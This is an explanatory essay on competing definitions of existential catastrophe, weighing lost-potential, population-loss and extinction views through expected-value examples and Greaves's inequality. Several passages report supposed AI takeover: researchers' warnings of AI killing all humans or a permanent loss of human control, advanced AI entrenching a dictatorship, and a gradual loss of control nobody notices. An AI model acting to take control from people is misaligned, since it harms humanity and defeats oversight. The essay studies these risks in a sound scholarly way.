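# Existential catastrophe: lost potential or mass death? Two definitions and what each counts as doom

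## Two ways to say what an existential catastrophe is

An existential catastrophe is an event that brings ruin on humanity as a whole. Philosophers, risk researchers and people who work on artificial intelligence (AI) all use the term, and nearly all of them apply it to human extinction. They disagree about what else counts. Some define it by the permanent loss of the long future humanity could otherwise have had, and others by how many people an event kills. The two definitions often cover the same events, since an event that kills everybody also ends that future, but an event can meet one definition without meeting the other.

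Suppose that a plague kills half of the people alive, about four billion, and the survivors' descendants rebuild civilisation within two centuries. Now suppose that a small group takes power over the whole world without killing anyone. Its surveillance is so thorough that nobody can ever remove the group from power, and people live badly under its rule for as long as they exist. The plague is far worse if we count deaths, but the dictatorship is far worse if we count lost potential. The plague sets humanity back two centuries in what may be a very long history, while the dictatorship prevents nearly everything good that could have come later.

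Under a lost-potential definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it destroys most or nearly all of humanity's future potential. A population-loss definition requires the event to kill at least a set number or share of people, often a tenth of humanity, usually within a stated time. An extinction definition counts only the premature end of humanity or of its descendants. The dictatorship therefore meets only the lost-potential definition, and the plague meets only the population-loss definition.

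*Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) begins with the extinction definition because it is the easiest to grasp, then describes a case that it handles badly. A totalitarian regime takes control of the Earth, watches everyone and allows no chance of escape. It lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano throws up so much ash that farming fails for decades and the last humans die. Under the extinction definition, the eruption is the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that the takeover did most of the damage, because after it something was bound to wipe out humanity.

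The philosopher Hilary Greaves points out that humanity will die out eventually whatever anyone does, if only because the universe will run down, so only premature extinction can count as a catastrophe. The definition also shouldn't depend on the fate of *Homo sapiens* as a biological species, because people could evolve into something else, or leave an uninhabitable Earth for good lives on other planets, without anything terrible happening. *Concepts of existential catastrophe* (Greaves, 2023) therefore words the extinction definition as the premature extinction of "Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life". Writers in this field generally mean something about that broad by "humanity".

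### Risk, permanence and expected value

An existential risk is the chance that an existential catastrophe will happen, so the risk can be real even if the catastrophe never comes. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gives the first atomic test as an example in *Existential Risks* (2002). Some scientists feared beforehand that the explosion might set the atmosphere alight. Physicists now know that it could not have done so, but Bostrom still classes the test as an existential risk at the time, because the people deciding whether to go ahead had to act on what they knew then.

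Writers in the field sometimes confuse "risk" with "catastrophe", which can make an estimate hard to interpret. A post for the organisation Convergence Analysis cites a model by Millett and Snyder-Beattie in which each pandemic of a certain kind has "a one in ten thousand chance of causing an existential risk". Taken literally, that would mean that almost no such pandemic carries any risk of extinction, which is hard to believe. Presumably they meant that one in ten thousand would cause an existential catastrophe, but reviewers of the model found the sentence unclear.

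The dictatorship differs from the plague in being permanent. Bostrom sorts risks by how many people they affect (one person, a local group, everyone) and by whether the harm is "endurable" or "terminal". A terminal harm either kills its victims or cripples them irreversibly. For a single person, his examples include death and a lifetime prison sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive. Existential risks are those that are both global and terminal. A world war with conventional weapons, or a Nazi-style empire that lasted ten years, would not count, since humanity could eventually recover. Bostrom adds that "endurable" does not mean acceptable.

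The same test applies to the fall of civilisation. The EA Forum's reference entry *Existential catastrophe* counts a collapse only if it is both global and irreversible. A global collapse from which people recover is a global catastrophe, meaning a worldwide disaster that leaves the future open. The philosopher Toby Ord makes the same distinction in *The Precipice* (2020), where he excludes new dark ages, "terrible though they would be", and reserves the term "existential catastrophe" for irreversible losses.

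The imagined dictatorship lasts forever by stipulation, but as Greaves notes, a person judging a real takeover shortly after it happened could not be certain that it would last, however secure the regime looked. They would have to judge it by probabilities, usually by using expected value, which is the average of the values of the possible futures, each weighted by its probability.

Take a world with only two possible futures, a long and flourishing one worth 100 and a ruined one worth 0. If the flourishing future has a probability of 80%, the expected value is

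0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80.

Suppose the plague and the hard centuries after it lower the probability of the flourishing future to 76%. Expected value then drops from 80 to 76, a loss of 5%. A dictatorship that nobody can ever remove lowers expected value to 0. If the dictatorship left a 1% chance of the flourishing future, expected value would be 1, still a loss of almost 99%.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord use this idea to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Their definition can count a regime's takeover as an existential catastrophe even if people might, with great luck, escape. A definition that required strictly permanent loss would not count the takeover if they did escape. The numbers above are invented, though, and the verdict on the plague depends on the 76%. If the deaths had left the survivors so exposed to further disasters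 that the probability fell to 10%, the plague would have been an existential catastrophe under this definition too. The death toll alone does not determine which probability is right, because that depends on what the survivors can rebuild.

### Why so much of the stake may lie in the future

To consider a bloodless takeover worse than four billion deaths, one has to think that the future holds vastly more than the present does. The case for this starts with how long humanity could last. *Homo sapiens* is about 200,000 years old, which Ord compares with around a million years for a typical mammal species and almost two million for *Homo erectus*. If a million years were a human life of eighty, humanity would now be sixteen. Humans could also outlast the typical species, because they can protect themselves in ways that other mammals cannot. The Earth should stay habitable for roughly a billion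 years, which Ord reckons is enough time for trillions of human lives, compared with the hundred billion or so people who have lived so far.

Other estimates are higher. In *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, their history of the field, Beard and Torres (2024) report the astronomer Carl Sagan's calculation that some 500 trillion people could come to exist if humanity survived on Earth for another ten million years. The four billion deaths in the imagined plague equal one for every 125,000 of those people. Bostrom later estimated that the local supercluster of galaxies could support 10²³ people per century, or 10³⁸ if future societies turned planets into computers and ran simulated minds on them.

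Those last figures depend on interstellar travel, and the larger one also depends on simulated lives being worth as much as biological ones. A reader can doubt both assumptions and still accept the argument. If humanity lasted only a tenth as long as Ord thinks it could on Earth, its future would still be five hundred times as long as its past. Ord also has in mind how good that future could be. Later generations might end diseases and injustices that people now take for granted, and might live far better than anyone has so far.

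In 2002, Bostrom looked back over the world wars, influenza, smallpox, the black plague and AIDS and called even the worst of them "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life". He wrote that they were tragic for the people they struck but did not much affect total human happiness and suffering or the fate of the species. This more or less follows if one adds up welfare across everyone who will ever live and treats a good life that never begins as a loss, though many readers will find it repellent.

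People most often reject the second of those assumptions. Greaves grants that premature extinction is enormously bad on a "total" view, which measures how good a world is by the sum of the welfare of everyone who ever lives in it. It is much less clearly bad on a "person-affecting" view, which ties good and bad to effects on particular people, or on a view that puts relieving suffering far ahead of creating happiness. Some writers hold that humans harm other animals so much that early extinction would be a gain. Greaves expects that many of these dissenters would still count a permanent world tyranny as an existential catastrophe. A person can worry about such a tyranny without accepting that 500 trillion unborn people have a claim on the present.

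### Where the terms came from

Warnings of human extinction are much older than the phrase "existential risk". In 1955 Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists declared that a war with hydrogen bombs might end the human race. In the 1980s Sagan and others warned that smoke from burning cities could darken the sky and starve the survivors of a nuclear war. These writers worried that particular dangers could cause extinction or the fall of civilisation.

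Beard and Torres date the study of existential risk as a unified field to Bostrom's 2002 paper, which introduced the term and shifted the emphasis to lost potential. Bostrom defined an existential risk as one where an adverse outcome would either annihilate intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He divided the possible disasters into four classes, and only one, the "bangs", requires anyone to die. In a "crunch", for instance, human life goes on but humanity never develops into what Bostrom calls posthumanity, a society of people whose minds and bodies technology has greatly enhanced. This is a rather specific idea of human potential, and a reader who doesn't want such a future could accept the general definition and still reject the example.

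In 2013 Bostrom replaced "annihilate" with "premature extinction", so dying out at the end of a full history would not count as an existential catastrophe. He also specified that the potential was for "desirable future development", so not just any growth would count. Ord's much shorter 2020 definition is "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". It doesn't mention extinction separately because an extinct humanity has no potential left. Greaves regards the 2013 and 2020 definitions as essentially equivalent.

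A literature on global catastrophes, a broader category, grew alongside this work. In their 2008 book *Global Catastrophic Risks*, Bostrom and the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković applied that phrase loosely to anything that might seriously damage human well-being worldwide. Researchers who wanted something they could measure or forecast instead defined a catastrophe by a minimum number of deaths, which is where population-loss definitions come from. Convergence Analysis complains that people sometimes use "existential" and "global catastrophic" interchangeably. That is a mistake, because the imagined plague is about as bad as a global catastrophe can be and may still leave nearly all of the future intact.

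People discussing AI have since adopted a term with no fixed meaning, "P(doom)". Short for "probability of doom", it refers to a person's own estimate of the chance that AI ends in disaster. The term appeared in a comment on the online forum LessWrong in 2009 and reached the wider public in 2023, when well-known AI researchers began to warn about the technology they had helped create. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explains that some people use "doom" to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society.

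The looseness was plain in September 2026, after a researcher's resignation from the AI company Anthropic brought the subject to millions of new readers. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) collected several warnings. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, spoke of AI killing all humans. Paul Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, expected that superintelligence built without better safeguards would mean a permanent loss of control, after which "most people could die". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken a year earlier of things going "really, really badly". The death of all humans is an existential catastrophe under the extinction and population-loss definitions. It is also one under the potential definition, unless the machines went on to create a good future of their own. A permanent loss of control could count under the potential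 definition even if everybody lived, if the machines then created little of value. Amodei's phrase is vague enough to cover both the plague and the dictatorship.

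## Ord's definition and how much potential must be lost

Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". This is much narrower than "really, really badly", which could describe almost any disaster. The definition can be short because Ord explains its main words elsewhere, and some don't mean what a reader might guess.

### What the words mean

Ord defines existential catastrophe in terms of humanity's potential, but he thinks that animals and the natural world matter too. In a passage that Convergence Analysis quotes, he explains that he focuses on humanity because humans are the only beings we know of who respond to moral reasons. He told the Future of Life Institute's podcast in 2020 that chimpanzees will never work out how to protect other species from a natural disaster. Nearly every other species will die out when the Earth becomes uninhabitable,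 unless humans or their descendants intervene.

Ord's use of "humanity" also includes any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. In the podcast he spoke of "our rightful heirs", who might be digital. To qualify, these successors must be able to realise one of the best futures that humans could have reached. A successor with very little value wouldn't count, nor would an intelligent species that happened to evolve after humans had died out.

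Convergence Analysis considered defining existential catastrophe by the universe's potential for value instead of humanity's, but kept Ord's version because human extinction might leave most of the universe's potential intact. Moral agents may exist on other planets, or may evolve on Earth after us. Convergence Analysis accepts the odd result that, in theory, an existential catastrophe might not be very bad if some other civilisation made good use of the part of the universe that humans would have had.

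"Longterm potential" refers to the futures that are still open. Ord pictures a huge cloud of paths that humanity could take, depending on what people do from now on. Extinction leaves only one path, which is whatever happens without humans. A permanent tyranny leaves several, all of them poor. A generation that wastes its opportunities hasn't destroyed any potential as long as its grandchildren can still take them up. Ord deliberately leaves open how the set of possible futures determines humanity's potential, so the definition still needs a way to measure it.

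The definition also needs some view of which futures are good. Bostrom ran into this problem in 2002 and left it unsolved. Many people alive today would very much like to live to see a transformed world. If a desirable future must include fulfilling that wish, Bostrom noted, even a smooth transition eighty years from now would be an existential disaster, because almost everyone alive today would have died before it came.

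Ord's definition doesn't include the word "permanent", but he makes clear that he means permanent destruction when he excludes new dark ages. The word is arguably unnecessary, because if survivors can rebuild, the rebuilt world was always one of the possible futures, and the disaster never destroyed it. Greaves agrees that the loss is irreversible by definition if "potential" means the best future still possible.

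With other measures, permanence has to be a separate condition. Greaves imagines a sadist who creates a vast number of people this century and tortures all of them. They outnumber everyone who could be expected to live after 2200, but they have no descendants, and life returns to normal once the sadist dies. The harm could be as great as that of extinction, yet the long future remains. Requiring permanence excludes this case. Ord doesn't require strict permanence, however, since he counts disasters that leave "some remote chance of recovery".

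### Bostrom's two definitions

Bostrom defined existential risk and left readers to infer the definition of existential catastrophe. His 2013 definition, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, refers to the "permanent and drastic destruction" of potential and, unlike Ord's, lists premature extinction separately. Greaves treats the two definitions as equivalent, which is right for nearly every case that anyone worries about, but they differ in some edge cases.

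Bostrom's and Ord's definitions differ in how they treat extinctions that might not be bad. In 2002 Bostrom considered the view, found in Schopenhauer and Greek myth, that it is better not to exist. If that view were true, he wrote, we should not count it as an existential disaster if humanity chose to stop having children. By 2013 he had dropped badness from the definition and counted every premature extinction, even one that would be fairly benign under some theories of value. Ord's definition has no separate clause for extinction, so extinction counts only if it destroys potential. Someone who thinks the human future holds nothing of value could reasonably say that extinction would destroy no potential in Ord's sense.

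The other difference concerns technology. Bostrom's 2013 scheme has a class called "permanent stagnation", in which humanity survives but never reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the highest feasible. If people lived as contented farmers until the Earth became too hot, they would fall into this class however good their lives were. Ord would first ask whether humanity could have done far better. He probably thinks it could, but he would judge by comparing possible futures rather than by the level of technology and economic output people reached.

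### Extinction, collapse and dystopia

Ord sorts existential catastrophes into three types by the outcome humanity can no longer escape. One type is extinction, which leaves a world without humans. One of Bostrom's 2002 examples is an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before its victims fall ill, then kills most of them.

An unrecoverable collapse leaves people alive but without civilisation. In an interview with Andy Fitch, Ord described a disaster that brings civilisation down and ruins the environment so badly that nobody can ever rebuild, and people live as foragers from then on. In an unrecoverable dystopia, civilisation survives, but in a terrible form with "little or no value". Ord's example is "a world in chains", where a totalitarian regime has gained global power and enslaved people.

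Some of Bostrom's cases don't fit neatly into any one of Ord's types. In Bostrom's "plateau", progress stops for good a little above today's level. People there still have a civilisation, perhaps quite a pleasant one, so "dystopia" seems too harsh a word. In his "recurrent collapse", civilisation repeatedly falls and recovers until humans die out, and each recovery succeeds for a while. Both could destroy most of humanity's potential, in which case Ord's general definition would still cover them.

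Ord's types don't map onto particular dangers either. In an interview, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures* (Wiblin, Koehler and Harris, 2020), he argued that humans control their own future because of their intelligence and ability to learn and work together, and that a more intelligent AI would take away this advantage. He asked how likely it was that humanity would then lose its "whole potential", which could happen through extinction or with everyone still alive. He also spoke of losing control "in a negative way", so what happens after humans lose control matters to him.

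### How much must be lost

In a passage quoted by Convergence Analysis, Ord says he leaves the threshold vague. He includes both complete destruction and "nearly complete" destruction, after which "some very minor types of flourishing" may still be possible. In every existential catastrophe, he adds, "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". The second condition is much stricter than the first. A 51% loss would remove the greater part of our potential, but the remaining 49% would not be "very little", so "most" is too weak a summary of what Ord means.

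Convergence Analysis worried that readers might make the opposite mistake and take "destruction" to mean total destruction, so it suggested "the destruction of the vast majority of humanity's long-term potential". A commenter replied that the extra words weren't worth adding to such a short definition. Convergence Analysis calls smaller permanent losses "non-existential trajectory changes", and warns that "non-existential" does not mean unimportant.

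Other writers set about the same threshold. Bostrom's 2013 paper describes a "dismally" flawed future as one that realises "but a small part of the value" that was possible, though his word "drastic" might suggest a lower threshold. The research group Forethought writes of a "near-total loss of value". Greaves, one of the few to offer numbers, suggests 90% as a cut-off but thinks 50% would also be reasonable. She doesn't mind that the choice is somewhat arbitrary, because the concept itself is vague.

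Others wanted a more precise definition. In *How would you define "existential risk?"* (EA Forum, 2021), Linch called Bostrom's 2002 definition "more than a bit vague" and asked for better ones. Forum writers have suggested cut-offs ranging from a loss of 10% of potential to more than 99.999%.

Bostrom's most cautious estimate of the stakes shows roughly how far apart these are. If Earth can support a billion people at a time for a billion years, that allows 10¹⁸ years of life. At roughly a century each, that makes 10¹⁶ lives, or 10,000 trillion. Suppose for simplicity that this is humanity's whole potential, that all the lives would be equally good, and that only their number matters.

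| Share of potential that must be lost | Largest future that still counts as a catastrophe |
|---|---|
| 10% | 9,000 trillion lives |
| 50% | 5,000 trillion lives |
| 90% | 1,000 trillion lives |
| 99% | 100 trillion lives |
| 99.999% | 100 billion lives |

The case for a low cut-off is that even a small share of this potential is enormous. A tenth of it is 1,000 trillion lives, about 125,000 for every person alive today. One forum writer found it odd to deny that a permanent loss of 40% was an existential catastrophe, and saw no natural break between losing 40% and losing 90%.

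But "existential" suggests something about as bad as extinction. *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, an essay on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, observes that writers use the term more often for the end of the species than in Bostrom's broader sense. Greaves counts an event as an existential catastrophe if it is nearly as bad as extinction, or worse. A future that keeps 60% of humanity's potential is not nearly as bad as extinction.

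A low cut-off may also count too many outcomes as existential catastrophes. *How hard to achieve is eutopia?* (MacAskill and finm, 2025) compares reaching a nearly ideal future to sailing to an uninhabited island, which is easier if the island is large and easy to see. If the island is small, meaning that few futures are nearly ideal, most of the futures people would gladly accept may fall more than 10% short of the best one. With a 10% cut-off, all of these would be existential catastrophes once they became permanent, and the term would no longer be reserved for the worst things that could happen. A cut-off around 90% seems closer to what Ord and Bostrom had in mind.

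In a reply to Linch about the Convergence Analysis post, its writer doubted that people's estimates of the risk would change much if the threshold for lost potential moved from 75% to 99%. The estimates would barely change if nearly all likely futures were either close to worthless or close to the best possible, since any threshold in between would sort them the same way. The philosopher Will MacAskill and Guive Assadi reject this picture. In *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026), they argue that people can greatly improve the long-term future in ways other than reducing existential risk. They explain in a summary, *Against Maxipok*, that values, institutions and the distribution of power could all become fixed in the coming century, and that people now alive could influence which ones do.

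If they are right, many likely futures lie in the middle, and the cut-off starts to matter. Suppose the cut-off is a loss of 90% of humanity's potential, and compare a permanent future that keeps 9% with one that keeps 11%. Only the first is an existential catastrophe, although the two are almost equally good and both fall far short of what was possible.

High cut-offs also give odd results. With a cut-off of 90%, a future that kept only 1% of the potential in the table would count as an existential catastrophe. Yet it would contain 100 trillion lives, about a thousand times as many as there have been so far. All of them could be long, free and happy, and historians living then might well regard their world as a triumph. Counting this future as a catastrophe also fits badly with Ord's remark about "very minor types of flourishing", since 100 trillion good lives are not minor.

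Ord acknowledges that it may seem strange to call a future catastrophic merely because it is far from the best. He compares it to parents choosing not to educate their child, who doesn't suffer immediately but may lose most of what life could have offered. The comparison works well for a humanity stuck for ever at today's level, with today's diseases and injustices. It is weaker for the 100 trillion, because we know what an educated life is like and that most children can have one, whereas nobody knows how much humanity could achieve. A good future also looks more like a failure as estimates of humanity's potential grow. Bostrom's highest estimate is at least 10⁵² lives, and by that estimate even a humanity that flourished in the Solar System until the Sun died would have lost nearly all its potential.

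### Catastrophes that don't look like one

An existential catastrophe happens when the potential is lost, which may be long before anybody suffers from it. Ord says that people alive today might make a climate disaster unavoidable without living to see it, and that the present would still be "the time of the existential catastrophe". His risk estimates for the next hundred years include delayed disasters if their point of no return falls within the century. Someone counting deaths would date the same disaster to the century when people died.

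The loss can also be gradual. One of the "whimpers" Bostrom described in 2002 is a race to colonise space. Colonists who use all their resources to send out more probes will outrun those who stop to build something worthwhile, and in the end the universe's resources may all go into the race. This could take a very long time, but Bostrom thought it might matter for decisions made fairly soon, because the race could prove impossible to stop once it had begun.

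People may not know that humanity has lost its potential. Greaves imagines a dictatorship that takes over the world and makes life grim for almost everyone. A resistance forms and expects to win within a few decades, but only the dictators' inner circle knows that advanced AI has made the regime impossible to overthrow. Greaves's sense is that the catastrophe happened at the takeover. If the resistance later learned the truth, its discovery would be evidence of a catastrophe but not itself a catastrophe.

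The victims in that story know that they are unhappy, but Ord also describes a "desired dystopia", a world that people choose for themselves. They might lock in a single fundamentalist religion, never come to recognise some serious form of injustice, or replace themselves with machines without realising that the machines can't feel anything. Christiano has described a future with AI in which there may never be a clear moment when people agree that things have gone wrong. He doesn't call it an existential catastrophe, but Convergence Analysis thinks it would be one.

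A catastrophe in Ord's sense does not have to harm anyone alive at the time. In the podcast he imagined everybody painlessly disappearing at the end of their natural lives, with nobody to follow them. He set this case aside because almost every realistic scenario would be terrible for the people who lived through it.

Bostrom's 2013 paper imagines a completely reliable genie that offers to give humanity any future it wants, and everyone manages to agree on a wish. The result could still be an existential catastrophe, because the future that looks best to everyone at that moment might be dismally flawed. People would then celebrate a choice that lost them nearly all their potential, and they might never find out.

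## Three ways to measure humanity's potential

To say that the genie's wish destroyed nearly all of humanity's potential, we need a way to measure that potential before and after the wish. Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* notes that Ord deliberately doesn't supply one.

Greaves considers three ways to measure humanity's potential: the value of the best future still possible, the expected value of the future, and its expected value if humanity acts as well as it can. One of her cases, "Dictatorship with narrow escape hatch", is useful for comparing them. A totalitarian regime takes over the world, and its structure and technology make it very likely to last until humans die out. People still have about a 1% chance of overthrowing it.

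As in the earlier example, a flourishing future is worth 100 and a ruined one 0. The chance of flourishing is 80% before the takeover and 1% after it.

### The best future still possible

If potential is the value of the best future still possible, it can fall or stay the same but never rise, because a future that is impossible now cannot become possible later. Greaves compares this to skipping a party and perhaps losing forever the chance to spend your life with someone you would have met there. An existential catastrophe would then be an event that drastically lowers the value of that best possible future.

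If humanity's potential is measured by its best possible future, the takeover does not lower it, even though humanity will almost certainly live under tyranny until it dies out. The best case was worth 100 before the takeover and is still worth 100, because people might overthrow the regime.

Greaves also doubts that any future becomes strictly impossible. The person who skipped the party might meet the same partner at a bus stop. Even after human extinction, a quantum fluctuation could in principle recreate humanity atom for atom. If every possibility counts, however remote, even extinction doesn't reduce humanity's potential.

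The obvious fix is to ignore absurdly unlikely possibilities. Greaves replies that any such rule depends on how large the probabilities are, which leads naturally to expected value. Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), for another purpose, uses a definition that sets a probability cutoff without taking an expected value. Its "best feasible future" is at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, so there is only a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing better.

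This cut-off excludes the quantum fluctuation but not the overthrow of the regime. A 1% chance of overthrow is a hundred times larger than 1 in 10,000 (0.01%), so the best feasible future after the takeover is still the free one worth 100. The takeover would count as a catastrophe only if the chance of overthrow were below 0.01%. Potential would also drop from 100 to 0 as that chance fell from just above 0.01% to just below it, a change that nobody living under the regime would notice.

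### What humanity could achieve if it acted well

One could measure humanity's potential as the expected value of the future, assuming humanity follows the best possible course of action. This fits everyday speech, in which a gifted student who never opens a book still has potential. It also fits Ord's distinction between destroying potential and wasting it. Greaves reports that Ord considers a similar definition in his note.

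Suppose that before the takeover, humanity had an 80% chance of a flourishing future, and ideal conduct would have raised that chance to 95%. Humanity's potential was therefore 95. It was not 100 because some dangers, such as an asteroid too large to deflect, could prevent that future even if people did everything right.

Greaves objects that many of the feared scenarios are catastrophes because nobody expects people to behave well in them. If all of humanity, including the dictators and their guards, followed the best possible policy, the dictators would step down and the guards would open the prisons, so humanity's potential after the takeover might still be close to 95. Assuming good conduct therefore leaves out the tyranny that the measure should count. The measure works better for physical damage, since ruined farmland stays ruined however well the survivors behave.

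A defender of this measure could assume good conduct only from the regime's victims, but would then have to decide whether informers and conscripts are victims, and the size of the loss may depend on the answer. The measure does work if machines enforce the regime so thoroughly that even the dictators could not end it, because good conduct would then achieve nothing, but many of the tyrannies people fear would not be enforced that way.

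### Expected value

Expected value depends on both how likely people are to behave well and what would happen if they did. In the escape-hatch case, it drops from 80 to 1.

| Measure of potential | Before the takeover | After the takeover | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best future still possible | 100 | 100 | None |
| Expected value if everyone acts as well as possible | 95 | About 95 | Almost none |
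| Expected value | 80 | 1 | Almost 99% |

Greaves concludes that "potential" is best understood as expected value. Defining existential catastrophe by lost potential is then equivalent to defining it by lost expected value, and she thinks it less confusing to leave the word "potential" out of the official definition.

Cotton-Barratt and Ord reached their expected-value definition in 2015 by comparing two imaginary regimes. In Example A, the regime lasts until a supervolcano erupts. The loss of potential is permanent, so this is an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition. In Example B, humanity has a slight chance of escaping, and it is unclear whether Bostrom's definition applies. It seems wrong to deny that the takeover is an existential catastrophe, since people should try to prevent it for all the same reasons. But if humanity does escape, it would be odd to call the loss permanent.

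Cotton-Barratt and Ord attribute the problem to treating potential as something humanity either has or lacks. Under their own definition, the takeover in Example B is a catastrophe as soon as it happens. "Value" in that definition means whatever people care about and want in the world, so it does not depend on a single moral theory.

If the regime later closes off the last chance of escape, they count that as a second existential catastrophe. In the numbers above, the takeover lowers expected value from 80 to 1, and losing that chance lowers it from 1 to 0. The second loss is only about an eightieth as large as the first, but it eliminates all the expected value that was left. Two existential catastrophes can therefore differ enormously in how much expected value they eliminate.

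Unlike the good-conduct measure, the expected-value definition does not preserve Ord's distinction between wasted and destroyed potential. Suppose people lose interest in the long future, and the chance that they will ever build a flourishing one drops from 80% to 5%. Expected value falls by more than 90%, even though every option remains open to later generations.

*Longtermist (especially x-risk) terminology has biasing assumptions* (Arepo, 2022) goes further and argues that once "unrecoverable" means "unlikely to recover", there is little reason to divide disasters into recoverable and unrecoverable ones. Nearly every setback changes the odds somewhat, and Arepo suggests that even the 2008 financial crisis carried some risk of premature extinction. People also disagree so much about the present odds that, by some estimates, humanity may already be in an "unrecoverable" state. Arepo would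 rather estimate the expected loss from each event directly. This is a fair point about setting priorities, but the category can still be useful without a sharp boundary, just as it is useful to distinguish mountains from hills.

### Sudden gains

Expected value can also increase sharply, as when people overthrow the regime in Example B and the expected value of the future may rise from 1 to 80 or more. Cotton-Barratt and Ord call an event that greatly increases expected value an "existential eucatastrophe", and the chance of such an event an "existential hope". They took the word "eucatastrophe" from J. R. R. Tolkien, who added the Greek prefix for "good" to "catastrophe", in its old sense of a sudden turn, to describe the unexpected rescues at the end of fairy tales.

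Their main historical example is the origin of life, which may have made the expected value of the Earth's future far greater. The rise of multicellular life and of intelligence may also qualify, to the extent that neither was inevitable. Greaves adds the industrial revolution as a plausible candidate and mentions space settlement, human enhancement and friendly advanced AI as possible future examples. If potential were the value of the best future still possible, none of these could be a eucatastrophe, because that value can never rise.

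The concept of a eucatastrophe also helps describe a regime that falls against the odds. The regime's takeover was an existential catastrophe, and humanity's escape was a eucatastrophe that made up for it. People were right to sacrifice almost anything to try to prevent the takeover, even though it did far less harm than they had reason to expect.

Greaves uses a simple model to ask whether pursuing eucatastrophes differs from preventing catastrophes. In the model, the future is worth 100 if humanity reaches some turning point, 10 if it survives but misses that point, and 0 if it goes extinct immediately.

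| Chance of reaching the turning point | Expected value now | Change if humanity reaches it | Change if humanity misses it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10.9 | +89.1 | −0.9 |
| 50% | 55 | +45 | −45 |
| 99% | 99.1 | +0.9 | −89.1 |

When the chance of reaching the turning point is 50%, reaching it adds about 80% to expected value and missing it subtracts about 80%. Raising this chance both increases existential hope and reduces existential risk. When the chance is 99%, success is largely expected, so only failure would be a large change. At 1% the reverse is true.

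Founding the first self-sufficient settlement on another planet would clearly be an event, but never founding one wouldn't happen at any particular time. Cotton-Barratt and Ord make the same point about a planet where life could have arisen but didn't. They find it more natural to say that the planet missed a eucatastrophe than that it suffered a catastrophe lasting billions of years.

They also suggest that people who try to make the world "robustly well-prepared" for whatever comes are increasing existential hope. Greaves doesn't see the connection. If more danger comes, preparing for it is simply another way to reduce existential risk.

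### Greaves's inequality

"A large fraction of expected value" leaves open what the fraction is a fraction of. Greaves answers with an inequality. An event C is an existential catastrophe if

E[V, p] − E[V, p_C] > α × (E[V, p] − E[V, p_X]).

In words, the event must lower expected value by more than a fraction α of what immediate, painless human extinction would cost.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
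| V | The value of each way the world could go |
| p | The probabilities that a particular person's evidence supports at a particular time |
| E[V, p] | Expected value: the average of V, weighted by the probabilities p |
| C | The event in question |
| p_C | The probabilities p, adjusted for the supposition that C happens |
| X | Humanity's immediate but painless extinction |
| p_X | The probabilities p, adjusted for the supposition that X happens |
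| α | The fraction that counts as large, such as 0.9 |

In the escape-hatch case, the left side is 80 − 1 = 79. The right side is 0.9 × (80 − 0) = 72, so the takeover is an existential catastrophe. The plague imagined earlier causes a loss of only 4, so it doesn't qualify.

Greaves compares the loss with the cost of extinction because the universe may contain value that has nothing to do with humanity. Suppose happy aliens in a distant galaxy add 1,000 to the value of every possible future. Expected value is now 1,080 before the takeover and 1,001 after it. The fall is still 79, but that is only about 7% of the total. If α applied to the total, nothing that happened to humanity could count as an existential catastrophe, because even extinction would remove only 80 out of 1,080. The inequality avoids this because the aliens' 1,000 appears in every term and cancels out.

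The left side can also be larger than the loss from extinction. If the regime made life so miserable that the future was worth −20, expected value would fall by 100, a quarter more than if humanity went extinct.

The benchmark fails, however, for anyone who thinks extinction would be no loss. Suppose someone believes humans will do so much harm to other animals that humanity's future has an expected value of −10 compared with extinction. The right side becomes 0.9 × (−10) = −9. For an event that changes nothing, the left side is 0, which is greater than −9, so every trivial event would count as an existential catastrophe. Greaves acknowledges that her approach assumes extinction would be enormously bad, and says people who disagree would probably need a different benchmark.

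### Why learning of a catastrophe is not a catastrophe

p_C is difficult to interpret. Extinction would leave nobody to make an estimate, so the simplest approach, waiting for C to happen and seeing how far people's estimates drop, would not work. A person may also become gloomier about humanity after a bad day or a tingle in the little finger, but Greaves points out that neither would be an existential catastrophe.

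The dictatorship described earlier, which Greaves calls "Secret lock-in", is a harder case. Nobody can overthrow the regime, but only its inner circle knows this. Greaves wants a definition that counts the takeover as an existential catastrophe, but not the resistance's discovery that the regime can't be overthrown.

Suppose that the resistance does not yet know the truth and considers 1,000 possibilities, all equally likely.

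| | The resistance finds strong evidence of lock-in | It finds none |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody can overthrow the regime | 95 | 5 |
| The resistance will overthrow the regime | 5 | 895 |

The future is worth 100 if the regime falls and 0 if it doesn't. It falls in 900 of the 1,000 possibilities, so the expected value is 90. In five of those 900, the resistance finds strong but misleading evidence, such as a forged document.

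One way to adjust for the discovery is conditioning, the usual way to update probabilities on new information. It keeps only the possibilities in which the discovery happens. These are the 100 in the middle column, and in 95 of them nobody can overthrow the regime. Expected value drops from 90 to 5, a fall of 85. This exceeds the threshold of 0.9 × 90 = 81, so the discovery would count as an existential catastrophe.

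But discovering the lock-in doesn't make the regime any stronger. Greaves therefore prefers an operation called counterfactual imaging, which keeps every possibility but changes it to what it would have been like if the discovery had happened. The five possibilities in which the lock-in stays hidden become possibilities in which the resistance uncovers it. The 895 in which the regime is vulnerable and no evidence appears become possibilities in which misleading evidence appears but the regime is still vulnerable. The regime still falls in 900 possibilities, so expected value stays at 90 and the discovery is not a catastrophe.

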